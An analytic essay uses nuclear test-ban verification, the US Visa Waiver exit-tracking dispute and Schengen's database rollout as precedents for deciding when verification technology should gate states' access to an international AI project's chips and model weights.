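Talks on ending nuclear tests began in 1955 and soon ran into a dispute about verification. In 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, told President Eisenhower that no country could test a bomb without others recording it, so a ban needed no inspectors. Eisenhower replied that this was true only of the largest explosions. The U.S. Department of State's history of the treaty, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, calls verification, especially of underground tests, the most persistent barrier to an agreement.

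In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries, including both superpowers, agreed on a network of 170 to 180 control posts on land and ten on ships. Inspectors would visit the sites of some seismic events that the instruments could not identify as earthquakes or explosions. A few months later, new data from American underground tests showed that these methods were less effective than the experts had believed. Reliable monitoring of events below 4.75 on the Richter scale would need more research.

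Inspections mattered more when the instruments could identify less. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three a year on its territory, while the United States lowered its demand to seven. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the instruments leave 100 events a year unexplained, five of them secret tests, and that inspectors choose events at random.

| Unexplained events a year | Chance that three inspections find a secret test | Chance that seven do |
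|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 31% |
| 20 | 60% | 92% |

Reducing the unexplained events to 20 through better seismology would raise the chance of detection more than four extra inspections would. Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious events, so their chances would be higher. Agreeing on five inspections would not have settled the matter, because the two governments also disagreed about the size of the area to inspect, the nationality of the inspectors, and what made an event suspicious enough to visit.

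While they argued, the three nuclear powers stopped testing for almost three years from November 1958, without a treaty or any agreed verification. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. The United States resumed within about two weeks.

The three governments broke the deadlock by leaving out underground tests. On 2 July 1963, Premier Khrushchev called for a ban covering only the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans, where both sides agreed that their existing systems could detect violations. Negotiators met on 15 July and finished within ten days. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October. The Soviet Union had rejected a similar Anglo-American proposal in 1962, and detection technology had not improved much since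 then, so a political change made the agreement possible.

The negotiators based the treaty's terms on what governments could observe. The treaty bans an underground explosion only if radioactive debris spreads beyond the country's borders, where other countries can collect it. It also bans peaceful explosions in the three environments, because outsiders would have had trouble telling them from weapons tests.

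The 1963 treaty took effect almost at once but covered less than Baruch's proposal, a comprehensive agreement whose main benefit would have arrived once the controls worked. The narrower scope was a serious drawback, because the United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground and conducted most of their nuclear tests after 1963. With less fallout to worry about, the public also had less reason to press for a complete ban. The parties stated in the treaty that they still sought one, but a comprehensive treaty did not open for signature until 1996 and has still not entered into force.

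### Why a 150-kilotonne limit was hard to check

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They signed it on 3 July 1974, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990, according to the Arms Control Association. To verify such a limit, a government has to measure an explosion's size as well as detect it.

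Seismologists estimate the yield *Y*, in kilotons, from the magnitude *m* of the shock:

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*.

The value of *b* is roughly 0.75, but *a* depends on the rock. Hot rock beneath the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the signal than the colder rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so equal explosions look larger in Kazakhstan. If an analyst's value of *a* is too low by 0.3, the estimated yield is too high by a factor of

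10^(0.3 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 2.5.

A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would then appear to be about 375 kilotons. The US government corrected for the difference, but scientists disagreed about how large the correction should be. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in 1988 that the seismic evidence was consistent with Soviet compliance.

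Even with the right correction, individual estimates vary. American officials often described the seismic method as accurate to within a factor of two, so a legal 150-kilotonne test might produce an estimate anywhere from 75 to 300 kilotonnes. If a country always tested at the legal limit, a government that made an accusation whenever an estimate passed 150 would wrongly accuse it about half the time.

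A few explosions of known yield at each site would have reduced the error in *a*. The two governments had agreed in 1974 to exchange data on such explosions, but only once they ratified the treaty. The United States later refused to ratify until verification improved, so it did not receive data that would have improved verification.

### The on-site method and the joint experiment

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, which measures the explosion from close by.

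1. Before the test, technicians lower a cable into a hole near the nuclear device.
2. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads through the rock.
3. Electrical pulses sent along the cable show how quickly the intact part gets shorter.
4. Analysts calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave, which is higher for a more powerful explosion.

The method's supporters claimed an accuracy of about 30%, which would put readings for a 150-kilotonne test between roughly 115 and 195. But foreign technicians have to reach the site before the explosion, and the host may fear that their equipment will reveal something about the weapon. The method also can't measure a test that the host keeps secret. Seismic stations, which the Soviet Union generally favoured, can work from thousands of kilometres away.

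The two governments tried both methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment. They exploded one device in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another in Kazakhstan on 14 September, and teams from both countries measured each explosion. The Soviet side could examine the American equipment in use, and the Americans could check their seismic estimates for Kazakhstan against a measured explosion.

After the experiment, the new protocol provided for both seismic monitoring and the on-site method for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Center credits the experiment's success with getting the treaty ratified. The negotiators no longer had to agree on which method was better, because a government that distrusted one could use the other.

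### Technology or politics?

| Event | Date | Time since signature |
|---|---|---|
| Companion treaty on peaceful explosions signed | 28 May 1976 | Almost 2 years |
| Talks on better verification begin | November 1987 | 13 years 4 months |
| First joint experiment | 17 August 1988 | 14 years 1 month |
| New protocols signed | 1 June 1990 | Almost 16 years |
| Treaty enters into force | 11 December 1990 | 16 years 5 months |

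The first two years of delay in ratifying the threshold treaty had little to do with measuring yields. A weapon and a device for digging a canal use essentially the same technology, so a state could have evaded the limit by calling its test peaceful. The Ford Library Museum's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* explains that the White House did not seek ratification until it had a second treaty covering peaceful explosions. President Carter then concentrated on negotiating a complete ban, and President Reagan wanted stronger verification of the threshold treaty before he would ratify it.

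Once the two governments began serious talks on verification, they needed less than three years to produce new protocols. More than 13 of the 16 years had passed before those talks started, so politics probably caused most of the delay. But the technical doubts were real, and a senator who heard that a reading of 300 might be legal had some reason to ask for better evidence. On-site measurement also became a serious option only in the 1980s, so the 1990 solution was not available in 1974. The governments could still have ratified the original treaty, exchanged the promised data and improved the protocol later.

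The wait did limited damage because both sides accepted the restriction in the meantime. In 1976 each announced that it would observe the 150-kilotonne limit pending ratification, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* adds that both had to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, since neither had declared that it would not ratify.

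The two sides had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because designers can't predict a yield exactly. A device meant to produce 145 kilotons might exceed the 150-kiloton limit, as the Nuclear Museum explains. This allowance helped with unexpectedly high yields, but not with the much larger errors in the other side's measurements.

This restraint lasted until the treaty entered into force, unlike the 1958–61 pause in testing. It was easier to maintain because both militaries could keep testing most of the weapons they wanted. The Baruch Plan of 1946 offered the Soviet Union no comparable benefit in the interim, because it let the United States keep making bombs while everyone else waited.

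### The claim that a treaty could not be verified

The later dispute over fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons, shows how much a government's judgment of verification can depend on who is in office. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, agreed to seek an "effectively verifiable" ban on producing such material for weapons. In July 2004 the United States announced that it still supported a ban but had concluded that effective verification was not realistic. It argued that inspections would have to be so extensive that they could expose important military secrets, and so expensive that many states would refuse them. Even then, it said, it would not be highly confident of detecting cheating.

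The United States proposed going ahead without waiting for better verification technology. Its draft treaty of May 2006 contained no international inspections and left each government to watch the others with its own intelligence services. Many other states, including American allies, wanted to keep the 1995 terms.

Critics of the American position, such as the independent experts of the International Panel on Fissile Materials, argued that the IAEA already inspected enrichment and reprocessing plants in countries without nuclear weapons and could use much the same methods in countries that had them. Finding secret plants would be harder, but inspectors already faced that problem elsewhere. Governments could protect military secrets by limiting what inspectors saw at sensitive sites. The critics accepted that some cases would be difficult, especially highly enriched uranium set aside for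 submarine reactors, because navies keep their fuel designs secret.

The two sides were partly using different standards. Secretly making 8 kg of plutonium, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a first bomb, greatly benefits a state with no nuclear weapons but adds very little for a state that already has tonnes. Inspections that would miss that amount could still detect production large enough to change the balance between nuclear powers. Whether verification counted as effective therefore depended on the size of the violation it had to find, and the 1995 terms did not specify a size.

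In 2009 the Obama administration returned to supporting a verifiable treaty. The change followed an election, and no new instrument explains it. But the American claim was only one cause of the deadlock. The conference takes decisions by consensus, and it was already stuck before 2004, largely because its members disagreed about what else to negotiate. In May 2009 it agreed on a programme that included talks on a verifiable ban, but Pakistan then blocked the talks, objecting that a halt to production would leave India with a larger stock. The 2004 claim had removed the agreed basis for negotiations, and withdrawing it was not enough to start them.

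### Partial agreement, joint testing and disputed readiness

A partial agreement needs to separate what is banned from what is allowed in a way that both sides can observe and that leaves each with something it wants. The 1963 treaty did this, because fallout crosses borders and underground tests could continue. The Baruch Plan had no equally convenient division, because the most important issue was whether one country would keep the bomb. Partial agreements can also become permanent. A fixed date for reopening the question of underground tests would not have guaranteed a full ban, but it would have made the question harder to postpone.

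The 1988 experiment is good evidence that a joint test can help rivals agree on a method, but weaker evidence that one can persuade reluctant governments to negotiate, because Washington and Moscow were already in talks when they decided to hold it. It probably helped that each side was both host and inspector, so neither could demand access that it was unwilling to grant.

The governments might have argued less about readiness if they had first agreed how large a violation the method had to detect and how often it could be wrong. The experts of 1958 could then have said which explosions their network would miss, instead of withdrawing a general assurance when new data arrived. Negotiators in 1974 could have decided whether an error of a factor of two was acceptable for a 150-kilotonne limit. Such a standard would also have made it easier to tell whether a government objected to the instruments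 or did not want the agreement, though it would not have made Stalin give up his bomb or Pakistan accept a smaller stock than India's.

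## What happened when joining a group waited for a computer system?

Entry has also depended on technology in groups unrelated to weapons. Two of them offered easier travel, and in both, applicants had to wait for a computer system run by the existing members. The US Visa Waiver Program lets citizens of selected countries visit the US for up to 90 days without a visa. The Schengen area is a group of European countries, most of them in the EU, that have abolished routine checks at their shared borders.

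### The 97% test

A country normally qualifies for the Visa Waiver Program only if US consulates refused less than 3% of its citizens' applications for tourist and business visas in the previous year. In August 2007 Congress allowed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to admit countries with refusal rates of up to 10% if their rates were falling and they cooperated on security. DHS first had to certify that two systems worked: one to screen travellers online before they flew, and an air exit system that could "verify the departure of not less than 97 percent" of foreign nationals leaving through US airports.

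At first, the exit system could rely on airlines' passenger lists. If DHS had not added biometric checks, such as fingerprints or photographs of faces, by 30 June 2009, it would lose its new power until it added them.

The test had a basic flaw because the 97% covered only visitors who left, while immigration officials worry about those who stay too long. If 1,000 visitors arrive, 900 go home and DHS matches 873 of those departures to earlier records, it scores 97%. If only 500 of the 1,000 go home and DHS matches 485 of them, it also scores 97%, although half the visitors are still in the country.

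DHS then chose a generous way of counting matches. Ford (2008), testifying for Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported in *Visa Waiver Program* that DHS planned to count a departure as verified if it matched any earlier record of the traveller, including a previous departure. On data from August 2007, this gave a rate of 97.10%, while matching departures only to arrivals would have given 92.8%. A senior DHS official told GAO that the department included the other records because they brought the rate up to 97%.

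Ford objected that the method could not show how many visitors had overstayed, that a match with a previous departure had no value, and that nobody checked the airlines' lists. DHS admitted it could not be certain that everyone listed as leaving had left.

DHS could reply that it was following the text of the law, which referred to people who "exit". Its critics thought Congress had wanted a system that would identify those who stayed. In *Senate Hearing 110-674*, one senator complained that DHS could meet the requirements only through a "limited interpretation" of them. Congress could have prevented much of this argument by stating which records counted as a match and whether the 97% referred to arrivals or departures.

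### Which countries entered before the power lapsed

According to GAO's *Visa Waiver Program* (2008), DHS planned to admit new countries by the end of 2008, but in September it had still not settled on how to do so. A DHS official said the department had to "make up the process as it went along". It was negotiating with Hungary, Latvia, Slovakia and Lithuania because it expected their refusal rates, which had been between 10.3% and 12.9% in 2007, to fall below 10%. It was not negotiating with Croatia, Israel or Taiwan, whose rates were already low enough. The United States had begun formal talks with the first group years earlier, and DHS noted that some of the countries hoping to join were partners in the Iraq war.

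DHS made both certifications by mid-November. The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Waiver Program* (2024) reports that the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and South Korea joined on 17 November 2008, and Malta on 30 December. It lists all eight as receiving the waiver, though Malta may not have needed it, since its refusal rate in 2007 was only 2.7%. DHS certified the online screening system as "fully operational" about two months before most travellers had to use it.

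The negotiations improved security in other ways. By June 2008, eight applicants had signed memorandums that covered reporting lost and stolen passports. South Korea had also let US officers work at its main airport to help stop high-risk passengers from boarding. These conditions concerned the applicants' own conduct, so applicants could start meeting them while DHS was still working on the exit system.

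### Why the biometric system missed its deadline

In April 2008 DHS proposed biometric exit checks at airports and seaports. It wanted the airlines to collect the data, but they objected. That September, nine months before the deadline Congress had set, Congress also required DHS to run at least two trials and report on them. DHS missed the deadline, and on 1 July 2009 it lost the power it had first used less than eight months earlier. The eight countries remained in the program.

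The power was still suspended in October 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. By July 2022, facial recognition covered about 80% of the relevant travellers, but the border agency had stopped aiming for 97% coverage because airlines took part voluntarily. Cameras sometimes failed, and airline staff skipped the facial scan for some families and wheelchair users to speed up boarding.

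A rule that took effect on 26 December 2025 allows the government to photograph all foreign nationals as they leave. Propis (2025) writes in *U.S. Borders Get a Biometric Upgrade* that the border agency expects to cover all commercial airports and seaports within three to five years. If so, the system will be ready between late 2028 and late 2030, about 19 to 21 years after the deadline. Propis works for a travel-industry association that wants more countries in the program. *CBP Expands Biometric Exit Controls* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that a substantial share of international departure gates had the equipment and that expansion was continuing.

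A deadline should put pressure on whoever can do the work. This one took a power away from DHS, but much of the burden fell on countries that could not make American airports install cameras.

### Poland's eleven-year wait

Poland's refusal rate was 25.2% in 2007, too high even for the waiver. The rate was later between 3% and 10% for several years, the range the waiver was meant for, but by then the power to grant it had lapsed. Poland joined in November 2019, eleven years after its neighbours, once its rate had fallen below 3%. It might have joined some years sooner if there had been a working exit system, though the United States could still have refused.

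Greece, Taiwan, Chile, Croatia, Israel and Qatar also joined by the ordinary route between the lapse and October 2024. The failure of the exit system delayed some countries but did not permanently exclude them, because they could still qualify on a measure that did not depend on that system.

The law would also have given applicant countries a fairer measure. Once the exit system worked, the government was supposed to use its data to set a maximum overstay rate, and a country below that rate could qualify even if its visa refusal rate was above 10%. An overstay rate is based on what visitors did, rather than on what consular officers expect visa applicants to do. But DHS said its departure data were too weak to calculate accurate overstay rates for countries already in the program. A country whose visitors nearly always went home on time therefore could not reliably prove it.

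A low refusal rate did not guarantee entry either. Cyprus had a rate of 1.8% in 2007 but was still outside the program in 2024. *Επαναξιολογούν οι ΗΠΑ το πρόγραμμα Visa Waiver, δεν έχουν ενταχθεί νέες χώρες* (Ανδρέου, 2026), a Cyprus News Agency report from August 2026, cited sources saying that the United States was reassessing the whole program and had added no new countries.

### The Schengen database

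Countries that stop checking travellers at their shared borders depend on one another's checks at the outer border. A guard in eastern Poland needs to know whether the German police are looking for the person in front of him, because that person might reach Berlin without being checked again. He can find out from the Schengen Information System, a shared database of wanted people and stolen property.

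Ten countries joined the EU in 2004, and most of them wanted to enter the Schengen area soon afterwards. The EU planned to connect them to SIS II, a second version of the database that would also store biometric data and link related records. The European Commission, the EU's executive, was responsible for building SIS II. According to *Council moves to introduction of "SIS I for all"* (Agence Europe news agency, 2006), the EU had planned to enlarge the area in October 2007, but delays to SIS II threatened to postpone this until 2009.

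The applicants had not caused these delays. The European Commission attributed them to late approval of the legislation that the designers needed. Crosbie (2006), in *Commission blamed for Schengen data shambles*, reported that internal and external auditors had also criticised the Commission's management. According to Agence Europe's *EU considering SIS I ahead of SIS II*, the Czech president, Václav Klaus, said that he and three other presidents considered the delay discriminatory.

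### Portugal's proposal

In mid-2006 Portugal proposed SISone4ALL, a project to connect the new countries temporarily to the existing database. It offered them adapted copies of the software it used itself. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency conclusions of the ad hoc meeting of technical experts* (2006), an October note on the experts' discussions, set the condition that the project must not delay SIS II any further.

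The ministers later accepted a delay. In December 2006 they approved the Portuguese plan, although the European Commission (2007) estimated that it would set SIS II back by six to nine months and add significant costs. All of the 2004 entrants except Cyprus took part: the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Poland, Slovakia and Slovenia.

Portugal had a political reason to hurry, because it would chair the EU's ministerial meetings in the second half of 2007. A diplomat told Agence Europe (*Postponed enlargement of Schengen area angers new member states*) that Portugal was doing everything it could to have the enlargement happen then. The nine countries entered on 21 December 2007, during Portugal's term but about two months later than first planned, and checks at airports ended the following March.

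The interim system replaced only the technology condition. Existing members still assessed how well each applicant guarded its external borders before agreeing to remove the internal ones. The old database lacked some of the planned functions, but existing members used it too, so they held newcomers to the same technical standard as themselves.

SIS II began operating in April 2013. The European Court of Auditors (2014) found that it was six years late and cost eight times the initial estimate. If the nine countries had waited for it, they would have entered more than five years later. Even if the interim project caused nine months of SIS II's delay, it saved them about four and a half years. The saving might have been smaller, since the nine governments would have kept pressing the Commission to finish SIS II.

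### Bulgaria and Romania

Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU in 2007 and wanted to enter Schengen next. In June 2011 EU ministers concluded that both met the technical requirements. Every existing member also had to agree to their entry, and that September the Netherlands and Finland refused because of concerns about corruption and organised crime.

The Schengen area's new database, SIS II, launched in 2013, but Bulgaria and Romania were still not admitted. Austria blocked both countries in December 2022, mainly because of irregular migration. Members lifted checks at air and sea borders in March 2024 and at land borders on 1 January 2025, thirteen and a half years after the two countries' technical approval.

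The objections about corruption may have been sincere, because a good database is of little use if a smuggler can bribe the guard who consults it. But the Schengen entry rules set no level of corruption at which a member had to stop objecting, so neither applicant could know how far it had to reduce corruption.

### What made the difference?

| Applicants | Who controlled the technology? | Was there an interim method? | Did readiness lead to entry? |
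|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that received the US waiver in 2008 | US government and airlines | Yes, airline passenger lists | Yes, but auditors disputed the method |
| Countries with refusal rates of 3–10% after June 2009 | US government and airlines | No, it had expired | The system was still incomplete in 2024 |
| Nine new EU members | European Commission and existing members | Yes, the old database | They entered five years before SIS II was ready |
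| Bulgaria and Romania | European Commission and existing members | They did not need one | No, they waited another thirteen and a half years |

Schengen's interim method was the old database, which stayed in use until its replacement was running. In the United States, the interim method was available only during an eight-month window, which closed on a fixed date whether or not the replacement existed.

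The applicants' influence also differed. The nine countries were already EU members, and Portugal, a Schengen member, argued on their behalf. Countries seeking the US waiver had no vote in Congress, and their allies in the executive branch in 2008 could not extend the deadline by themselves.

In both cases, politicians wanted to admit particular countries by a particular date before officials had settled how to meet the technical condition. DHS then found a way of counting that met the condition, and the EU changed the system that applicants had to join. The EU's approach was more honest, because everyone knew that SIS II was unfinished. Bulgaria and Romania had the opposite problem, because they passed the technical test but were still kept out by a veto. As with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, political will seems to have affected the date more than the equipment did.

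### How far the comparison goes

A mistaken admission to either group would have done far less harm than a leaked copy of a frontier model's weights might. The United States removed Argentina from its program in 2002 and Uruguay in 2003, after economic crises led more of their citizens to enter without visas and stay to work illegally. In 2023 it shortened the travel authorisations of Hungarian visitors and limited each to a single entry. Schengen members can temporarily bring back border checks. Mistakes can still be serious, and Ford notes that some of the September 11 hijackers had overstayed. But a government can stop admitting people as soon as it discovers the problem.

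The two cases are therefore better evidence about hosted use and rented computing power than about model weights, which a joint project could not take back.

The technology was also easier in both travel cases. Police databases and passenger records already existed, and most of the delay came from management, legislation and the airlines. Hardware that can protect weights from the government that owns the hardware still requires research, so it could take longer even if every member wanted it. Neither travel system was designed to catch a government directing a deception. DHS was looking for individual visitors who had overstayed, and those visitors could not order an airline to falsify its passenger list.

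## Would waiting for technology keep applicants out indefinitely?

If a membership tier opens only when a verification method is ready, a member that wants to keep a state out of the joint project may never have to vote against its admission. The member can decline to fund the method instead.

### How a wait could become permanent

Suppose the members set the budget for verification research and also decide when a method is ready. A member that wants to keep its advantage can vote for a small budget, which sets the work back several years, and then ask for more tests. The applicant can't prove bad faith, because a member that honestly feared theft would ask for the same tests.

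Some in China already suspect such motives. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits as "a trap". A commentator quoted by Asia Times accuses Washington of using AI talks to lock other nations into permanent disadvantage.

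New AI capabilities would also give members legitimate reasons to add conditions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concentrates on large initial training runs but notes that governments may later need to control further training or the everyday use of models. A project that had spent five years learning to detect large training runs would then need a way to verify those activities.

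Lowering an existing limit can have the same effect. Forethought's draft treaty requires permission for training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, whereas Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴, partly because nobody knows what scale is dangerous. On the round figures used earlier, a 100-day run needs about 290,000 chips at the higher limit and 290 at the lower one. The allowance for uncovered chips suggested earlier would fall from 16,000 to 16. A monitoring system that had passed its test could therefore fail after the limit was lowered, even if its equipment hadn't changed.

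The EU's AI Act has a movable limit of this kind. It presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose a systemic risk, and some researchers want to raise the figure to 10²⁶. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the act allows updates but specifies no formula for them. Under an accession rule written this way, applicants would not know what standard they had to meet.

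Whether new conditions keep a tier closed depends on how often they arrive and how long each takes to meet. Assume that members add *a* conditions a year on average, at random times, and that engineers need *w* years to satisfy each one. In the long run, the chance that no condition is outstanding on a given date is

e^(−*a* × *w*).

If members add one condition every five years and each takes five years to meet, the tier is open about 37% of the time. If they add one every year, it is open 0.7% of the time and opens about once every 150 years. In practice, the applicant is then excluded indefinitely, even though engineers meet every condition within five years.

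### States that stop waiting

An excluded state may build its own programme. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that China was ordering few of NVIDIA's H200 chips while it tried to build its own supply (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thought China was probably many years behind. President Trump said of chips the same day, "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

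A long wait can become longer if the applicant state develops its own chips and models in the meantime. It then gains less from joining, so it will accept fewer inspections. It also has more hardware that the members' verification methods don't cover, which makes the technology condition harder to meet.

Members also have a reason to settle with an applicant that could build a rival programme. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If that is right, withholding a model's weights from China for six years would protect little after the first few months, though newer models would still be worth protecting. A country with no frontier developer has no such leverage and would face the full delay. The applicants least able to build a rival would therefore tend to wait longest under a technology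 condition.

### Four conditions at once

Delays also grow when a tier depends on several mechanisms. Say that access to weights requires four: reliable location checks, recomputation, protected chips and tamper-evident cases. If each has a 70% chance of being ready by a certain date, and the four are independent, the chance that all are ready is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 24%.

A fifth condition with the same odds would reduce this to 17%. For four conditions to have a 70% chance of all being met, each would need odds of about 91%.

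The mechanisms are unlikely to be independent, because all of them need money from the same governments. Assume a 60% chance that governments pay for a serious programme. With the programme, each mechanism has a 90% chance of being ready in time, and without it 40%. Each one's overall chance is still 70%, since 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. But the chance that all four are ready rises to

0.6 × 0.9⁴ + 0.4 × 0.4⁴ ≈ 40%.

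| Relationship between the four mechanisms | Chance that all are ready |
|---|---|
| Every success in one comes at another's expense | As low as 0% |
| Independent | 24% |
| All depend on the same funding decision | 40% |
| All succeed or fail together | 70% |

The top row is an extreme case in which the four mechanisms compete for the same few engineers. Each has a 30% chance of failing, and these chances add up to 120%, which is enough for at least one to fail every time. The field is short of skilled people, so some competition is likely, though a larger budget would ease it.

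The number of mechanisms the rule requires matters more than how correlated they are. If any one of the four were enough, the chance of having at least one by the date would be 99% if they were independent and 95% if they all depended on the same funding decision. Founders should therefore ask whether each condition could be met in another way. Recomputation and a processor that checks agreed rules might be alternatives, since both help show what chips compute. Location checks can't replace a protected chip, because knowing where a machine is doesn't stop its owner from copying the weights.

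### What members gain by waiting

The best reason to wait before sharing weights is that members can't take them back. An applicant admitted five years late loses five years of use, but a mistaken admission may be permanent.

A weak check can also be worse than none if members trust it too much. Suppose that one applicant in ten would abuse the weights, and that these applicants are already breaking a rule that inspectors might notice. The inspectors catch half of them and never accuse an honest state. After a clean report, the chance that the applicant is one of the abusers is

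0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3%.

Members who believed that the inspectors caught 95% of cheats would put the chance of an attempted theft at about 0.6%. Under the invented values used earlier, a theft does 1,000 units of harm and a safeguard stops half of all attempts, so these members would expect to lose about 3 units. They tolerate 5, so they would approve the transfer, but the real expected loss is 26. Without the inspection, they would have expected to lose 50 units and refused.

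Waiting might also bring money into verification research, if everyone knew what a successful method would unlock. An applicant that valued a tier at $1 billion a year would break even on $100 million of research if it gained access just over five weeks sooner. That is far more than the $4.1 million in grants that one family of designs received in 2024. But if the applicant thought there was only a one-in-four chance that members would grant access once the method worked, the research would have to bring access forward by almost five months to break even. Applicants may also hold back in the hope that others will pay for the research. A reward attracts money only when the rule specifies exactly what will earn it and makes it hard for members to refuse.

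These arguments apply much more to weights than to privileges that the project can withdraw. They also assume that the delay is finite.

### Will the hardware arrive before the AI it is meant to control?

OpenAI says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company's target is weak evidence of when something will happen, but some independent forecasts aren't much later. Scher and colleagues cite experts whose median dates for AI automating AI research and development range from 2028 to 2033. After that, they warn, AI systems could produce far more capable successors within months or a few years.

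According to the estimates given earlier, secure chips would become widespread between June 2032 and December 2034 if serious work starts now. The last row of the table below is a hypothetical slow case.

| When AI automates AI research | If secure chips are widespread in June 2032 | If in December 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | 4 years 3 months late | 6 years 9 months late |
| Mid-2033 | 1 year early | 18 months late |
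| Mid-2045 | 13 years early | More than 10 years early |

A first batch of protected chips, enough to lend one model, could be ready sooner, in June 2028 in the fastest estimate, which is three months after OpenAI's target.

If the slow case is right, applicants lose some useful years by waiting, but there is time to build the hardware. If OpenAI meets its target, the arguments for and against waiting both get stronger. A model that could do AI research would be much more dangerous if stolen than today's models, so members would have better reasons to guard it. But applicants would spend the most important years outside the project and would have more reason to start programmes of their own.

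Automated researchers might shorten the wait by designing verification equipment and finding its flaws. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an AI system that both sides trusted might judge evidence without revealing either side's secrets, though this would need favourable progress in AI. But factories would still have to make the chips, and members would want years of honest operation to measure false alarms. Attackers would also have automated researchers, so a device that had resisted human experts would need retesting.

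Scher and colleagues also argue against leaving verification until the danger is obvious. They expect that the longer governments delay an agreement, the more AI hardware will spread and the less the world will depend on a few chip suppliers, both of which make monitoring harder. Because the dates are so uncertain, a project would be unwise to make every privilege wait for equipment that may not be ready until the 2030s. It could grant the privileges that today's verification methods support and delay only access to model weights.

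### Remedies and what they cost

Inspectors can replace some of the missing technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that greater access, such as visits to data centres, "can often substitute" for technical methods. For example, chips that securely report their own location still need development, but inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

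The same approach can help verify what the chips compute. One option, described earlier, is to limit the bandwidth between groups of about 128 chips. The paper suggests this would need only minor changes to existing equipment, plus physical access for inspectors to check the cables. Operators could also show inspectors some of their code for a limited time. Inspectors would then know what certain jobs were and could learn to recognise similar ones from their power use. Interviews and whistleblower protection could cover claims that no instrument measures.

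These checks are intrusive. A visitor who looks for forbidden training may learn how a company designs its models or which targets matter in a war, and Scher and colleagues list such leaks among the risks of their proposed treaty. Cost is a smaller problem. Assuming $250,000 a year per inspector, six resident inspectors at each of ten sites would cost $15 million a year, or 5% of the price of 10,000 chips at $30,000 each. Substitution also has limits. The paper says most of the methods it reviews still need years of research, and inspectors can't show that no one has a hidden copy of a model.

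The founders could set a date after which an interim method is enough. For example, if no protected chip had passed its test by January 2032, the project might lend a two-year-old model to a small, guarded site with a restricted connection. This would remove much of the benefit of stalling. As with Schengen's old database, the interim method should stay in use until its replacement works. But members that distrusted the interim method might refuse to sign or insist on a very distant date, and applicants that found it easier than the final method would have less reason to help finish that one. If the method involved sharing model weights, members would also be accepting an irreversible risk in advance, whatever they learned by 2032.

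A treaty could limit the members' control of the budget by reserving 1% of the project's spending for verification research every year and letting applicants inspect the accounts. In the example with four mechanisms, guaranteeing the serious programme would raise the chance that all four are ready from 40% to 66%. The requirement would also take engineers and money from the project's main work. Members could still spend the research money badly, for instance by giving it to national laboratories whose findings no applicant would accept, so applicants should have a say in who receives it.

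Partial privileges could give a waiting applicant hosted use, a small quota of chips or selected research. They pose little risk to members because the project can usually stop or limit them. But members may then feel no hurry to grant the rest, much as the pressure for a complete nuclear test ban eased after the partial treaty of 1963. Increasing the applicant's allowance by a fixed amount each year, unless the project found a violation, would make such a delay less likely. However, it would increase members' exposure even if their verification equipment had not improved.

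Letting applicants take part in the testing would make it harder for members to invent reasons for delay. The applicants' engineers would see the results and could object when a member asked to repeat a test that had already succeeded. They would also learn which attacks nearly worked, and this knowledge is useful to a state that plans to cheat. Members gain the same knowledge from their own tests, so excluding applicants doesn't remove the problem. Smaller states without a suitable laboratory would have to share one.

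A ban on later conditions would stop the standard from moving, but it is the riskiest remedy if it has no exceptions. If the founders had fixed every condition in 2020, they would probably have missed some dangers that worry governments now. A narrower ban could freeze the conditions for models that exist when a state applies and allow new conditions for later models. The treaty could also require existing members to meet any new condition by the same date as applicants or lose the privilege. Members would then have a reason to propose only conditions they considered worth the trouble, but they might also hesitate to propose a necessary one because it would inconvenience them too.

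### One applicant's timeline

Suppose a state applies in January 2027 for the right to buy 10,000 chips a year. The rules require recomputation equipment, which becomes available in January 2032, followed by a year's trial. In January 2031 the members also require a method for detecting training spread across many small sites, and engineers need five years to develop it. These dates are invented, though the 2032 date fits the estimate given earlier for equipment added to existing data centres.

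The state can start buying in January 2036 without any remedy, or in January 2033 with a ban on adding conditions later. If inspections can replace recomputation, the state starts buying in July 2029, after the project spends 18 months hiring inspectors and limiting the connections between groups of chips and then runs a one-year trial. But without the ban, the new condition stops the state's purchases from January 2031 until January 2036.

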